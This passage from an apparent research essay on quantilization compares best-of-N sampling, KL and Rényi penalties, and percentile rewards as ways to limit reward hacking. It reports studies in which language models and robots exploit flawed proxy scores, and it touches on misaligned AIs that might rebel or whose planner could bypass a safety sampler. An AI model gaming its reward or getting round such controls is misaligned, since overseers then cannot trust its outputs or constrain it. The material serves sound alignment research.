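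The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation, which only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat. In the other two games, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one game in which Taylor's guarantee applied. A likely reason is that the networks were poor copies of the distributions they were meant to learn. At q = 0.01, only about four of the 380 pinball games remain, and lowering q didn't reliably raise even the pinball agent's own score. Hopper had more data, and people who leaned forward also tended to travel further, so selecting attempts by the flawed score still favored good ones.

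### Best-of-N sampling

Recent research has mostly studied best-of-N sampling, which is closely related to quantilization. The system draws N candidates and returns the one that scores highest. An output must be among the N draws to be returned, so best-of-N makes it at most N times as likely as it is under the base distribution, which is Taylor's limit with q = 1/N.

Best-of-N favors the very top of the ranking, while a quantilizer ignores rank within its slice. In the earlier example, one manager in 500 would end safety inspections, and the agent drew 200 drafts. If plans without inspections score best, an agent that submits the top draft ends the inspections about 33% of the time. An agent that picks at random from the best ten drafts ends them at most 4% of the time.

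*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction in which the winner has usually overestimated the prize. The paper proves that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. In the harmful case, it rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

One of their remedies is soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection at its best setting got about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring response. But finding the best setting requires some true scores, and a quantilizer's bound is meant for designers who have no such information about hidden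 harm.

The fall can be steep. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and lowered the score of any answer that this network predicted badly. With this penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Dropping the reward model and choosing the most typical answer raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard to 22.1%. The penalty improves the ranking, but the method still picks the single highest-scoring answer. Taylor's bound wouldn't have helped much, because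 it protects against things the base model rarely does. If the base model is wrong one time in five, the bound allows a quantilizer with any q below 0.2 to be wrong every time.

Robots have the same problem. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot propose up to 75 short sequences of movements, predict the result of each, and carry out the best. This is close to how a brain-like agent would use its world model. With perfect predictions, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share with safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With flawed predictions, safe completion rose only to 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%.

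Performance on some tasks got worse as N rose. On one group of human-safety tasks, with a predictor that exaggerated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as N went from 30 to 75. Even when the researchers filtered out movements predicted to be unsafe, the number of choices that were in fact unsafe rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. When the errors were in the arm's dynamics, soft selection raised safe completion by about four percentage points.

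The robot also chose again after every five control steps, up to 40 times in a task. Each choice could make a movement at most 75 times as likely, but these factors can multiply over a whole task, as they do for a step-by-step quantilizer.

### Penalties for leaving the base model

Developers more often train a model to maximize a score minus a penalty on its KL divergence from a base model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the standard formula for the optimal model, which multiplies each output's base probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales, where β is the strength of the penalty. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their scores differ by 10β, the better-scoring one becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Setting β therefore doesn't cap how much more likely a rare output can become, unless the scores have a limit.

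*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true utility plus an error. It shows that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not extremely rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence from the base model, but no more true utility than it has.

For example, suppose the base model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an output that scores above a million. A new policy raises this chance to one in 100,000 and otherwise copies the base model. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.00015 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the chance to at most one in ten billion.

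Quantilizing doesn't fully avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among all outputs whose score is above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. They assume that the error in the score is independent of true utility. If the error has a much heavier tail than true utility, expected true utility falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises, because nearly every output that passes does so because of a huge error. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit. So with heavy-tailed errors, a very low q could weaken the safety guarantee without improving on the base model's expected utility.

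The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text with unusually high rewards, they found that using the best example 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add only 0.026 to the average reward. They warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, since many real-world quantities are.

In a follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in probability. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the score can inflate, under conditions where limiting KL divergence does not. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order: at order 1 it equals KL divergence, and as the order grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of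 the largest probability ratio.

In the example above, the divergence is 0.00015 nats at order 1, about 4.6 at order 2, and 16.1 as the order goes to infinity. A quantilizer caps the last of these at log(1/q), so it seems to be the strictest member of this family, although Zhang and colleagues don't discuss quantilizers. In their experiments, higher orders reduced the inflation and kept the proxy closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did.

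Another way to get a cap is to change the score. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces an output's raw reward with its percentile among the base model's outputs, from 0 to 1. Because this score can't exceed 1, the standard formula caps the ratio at about 1/β when β is small. A perfectly trained model with β = 0.1 would therefore make any output at most about ten times as likely as the base model does.

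Several methods can thus share one worst-case limit, so we can compare them by how much selection they achieve under it. In the table, each method can multiply an output's probability by at most ten. Best-of-Poisson, another method from Khalaf and colleagues, is best-of-N with a random number of draws.

| Method | Setting | Average percentile of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 95.0 |
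| Best-of-N | N = 10 | 90.9 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 10 draws on average | 90.1 |
| KL penalty on percentiles | β = 0.1 | 90.0 |

The quantilizer ranks first, as Taylor's optimality theorem requires. In practice the difference between it and best-of-N is small, and best-of-N is simpler because a quantilizer needs extra samples to find its cutoff.

Designers could also try to correct the score. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study which outputs people should check before training starts in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Their simplest example has one good output and many bad ones that an automated judge overrates. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, the base model produces one of them 0.1% of the time, and each human label corrects the judge only on the output it covers. By their theorem, even with 71,000 labels on the base model's ordinary outputs, a heavily trained model would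 very probably still produce bad outputs at least 11% of the time.

They instead propose checking outputs from a model already trained against the flawed judge, giving extra weight to the model's rarer outputs. About 1,500 labels are then enough. Checking these outputs also reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, while checking ordinary outputs did not. For comparison, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and no labels would produce bad outputs at most 1% of the time.

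### Limiting an agent to human-like movements

A different approach limits which actions an agent can take, but not how often it takes them. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues describe a method called MAQ, which cuts recordings of human control into short sequences of movements and compresses them into a fixed set of codes. An agent then learns by reinforcement which code to use in each situation, and a decoder turns the code back into movements.

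When added to three existing learning algorithms, MAQ made all of them move more like people on simulated hand-control tasks. Longer sequences improved both the resemblance and performance. People who watched pairs of videos ranked a MAQ agent as the most human-like of the learning agents.

The similarity to quantilization is limited. MAQ's agent can choose the same rare sequence every time if that earns the most reward, and it can join ordinary sequences into a plan that no person would carry out. It resembles a maximizer that builds its plans from human movements. Still, the method shows that an agent can keep much of the benefit of reinforcement learning while its movements stay recognizably human. It also avoids having to translate predictions into actions, because the recordings contain the control signals.

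### Where the base distribution could come from

Designers who want a true quantilizer have three plausible sources of human behavior. The ratings below are judgments from the evidence so far, because nobody has compared all three directly.

| Source | Ease of sampling | Fidelity to people | Loss of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language model | Easy for text | Mixed; often less varied than people | Probably modest |
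| Separately trained imitator | Easy after training, but needs recordings of the task | Better on familiar tasks, doubtful on new ones | Large outside the recorded tasks |
| Brain-like agent's world model | Hard; nobody has a method | Possibly high, but hard to check | Probably the largest |

A language model is the practical choice for written plans. Designers can draw a thousand drafts from it immediately, preferably from a version without assistant training. The model's main weakness is that it learned from everything people put online, including fiction and writing by people unfit to run a factory.

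A separate imitator gives designers more control over whom they model. They could record careful managers, leave out reckless ones, and keep the model away from any planner that might influence it. However, Carey's experiments show that a low q uses up data quickly. If designers train only on the top 1% of 10,000 recorded plans, they have 100 left. They can avoid this by training on all the plans and filtering the model's outputs, but the imitator is least reliable on rare plans.

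A brain-like agent's world model could be the most accurate source of predictions about human behavior, since the agent would keep learning about people and would understand physical situations as well as text. But once designers had learned to sample from the model and made a protected copy, it would have few practical advantages over a separate imitator. Its accuracy also wouldn't make up for the ability the agent loses by choosing only what people would choose.

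### Where the agent's ability comes from

That loss depends on why an AI system is competent. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that when a current language model does something skillful, 99% of the explanation is that people would write something similar in that situation. For a brain-like agent, 99% of the explanation would be that the action is part of a plan the agent wants to carry out because of past and present rewards.

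Byrnes uses invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much pretraining contributes to a language model's ability. The model might produce the proof with a probability of 10^−50 before any training, 0.1% after pretraining on human text, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining contributes about 156 bits of this improvement, and all later training contributes about 8. A quantilizer that drew from the pretrained model with q = 1/300 and ranked proofs perfectly would also succeed 30% of the time. If real models are anything like this, quantilizing a pretrained language model sacrifices little capability compared with training it further.

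Suppose a brain-like agent, by contrast, could work out a plan that would save the factory $4 million but that only one manager in ten million would propose. With q = 0.001, the agent could submit it at most one time in 10,000. The agent could still use its own understanding to rank the managers' drafts, but this would add only ten bits of selection. If Byrnes is right, that limit would leave unused most of what makes such an agent worth building.

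In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades, so starting from imitation clearly doesn't keep a system at the human level. But those systems were also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and the results alone don't show how much each kind of training contributed. Byrnes says that the 99% figure might stop holding if reinforcement learning scales up enough, and that concern about deception should then grow. In that case, quantilizing would also sacrifice more of a language model's ability, because more of that ability would lie outside what people do.

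If an expert given a month would find a new proof of this kind one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would still find it at most one time in a million. But quantilization may be least necessary in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so the score omits little that matters, and a maximizer that can only write proofs has few opportunities to cause harm. The scores for running a factory or advising a government omit much more, so human precedent is a more valuable safeguard there, and it may be worth giving up superhuman plans to have it.

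### Training a quantilizer

In June 2026, the research organization Forethought published *Risk-Averse AIs*, in which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be cautious about resources. An AI trained this way would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to be misaligned, people might be able to pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a likely but modest payment to an unlikely victory.

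When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked about Taylor's paper, someone, apparently one of the two authors, replied that quantilization is a cool idea, similar in spirit to the proposed risk aversion, but that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The reply added that the risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Risk aversion is therefore easier than quantilization to reconcile with ordinary training, which rewards whatever scores highest, because a quantilizer has to pass over its top-ranked option most of the time.

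Others have suggested that it shouldn't be hard to make a quantilizer from a language model now, although they expect it to perform poorly. The two views are about different tasks. Designers can add a sampler to a finished model with a few lines of code and no further training. It is much harder to train a single network that is never more than 1/q times as likely as people to take any given action. Training on filtered samples only approximates this limit, a KL penalty on raw scores doesn't enforce it, and tests can't easily confirm it for rare actions.

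A brain-like agent would need at least the external sampler, but its planner could learn to bypass that sampler. Training the whole agent to behave as a quantilizer would remove the conflict between planner and sampler, but nobody has proposed a reward function that would produce such an agent.
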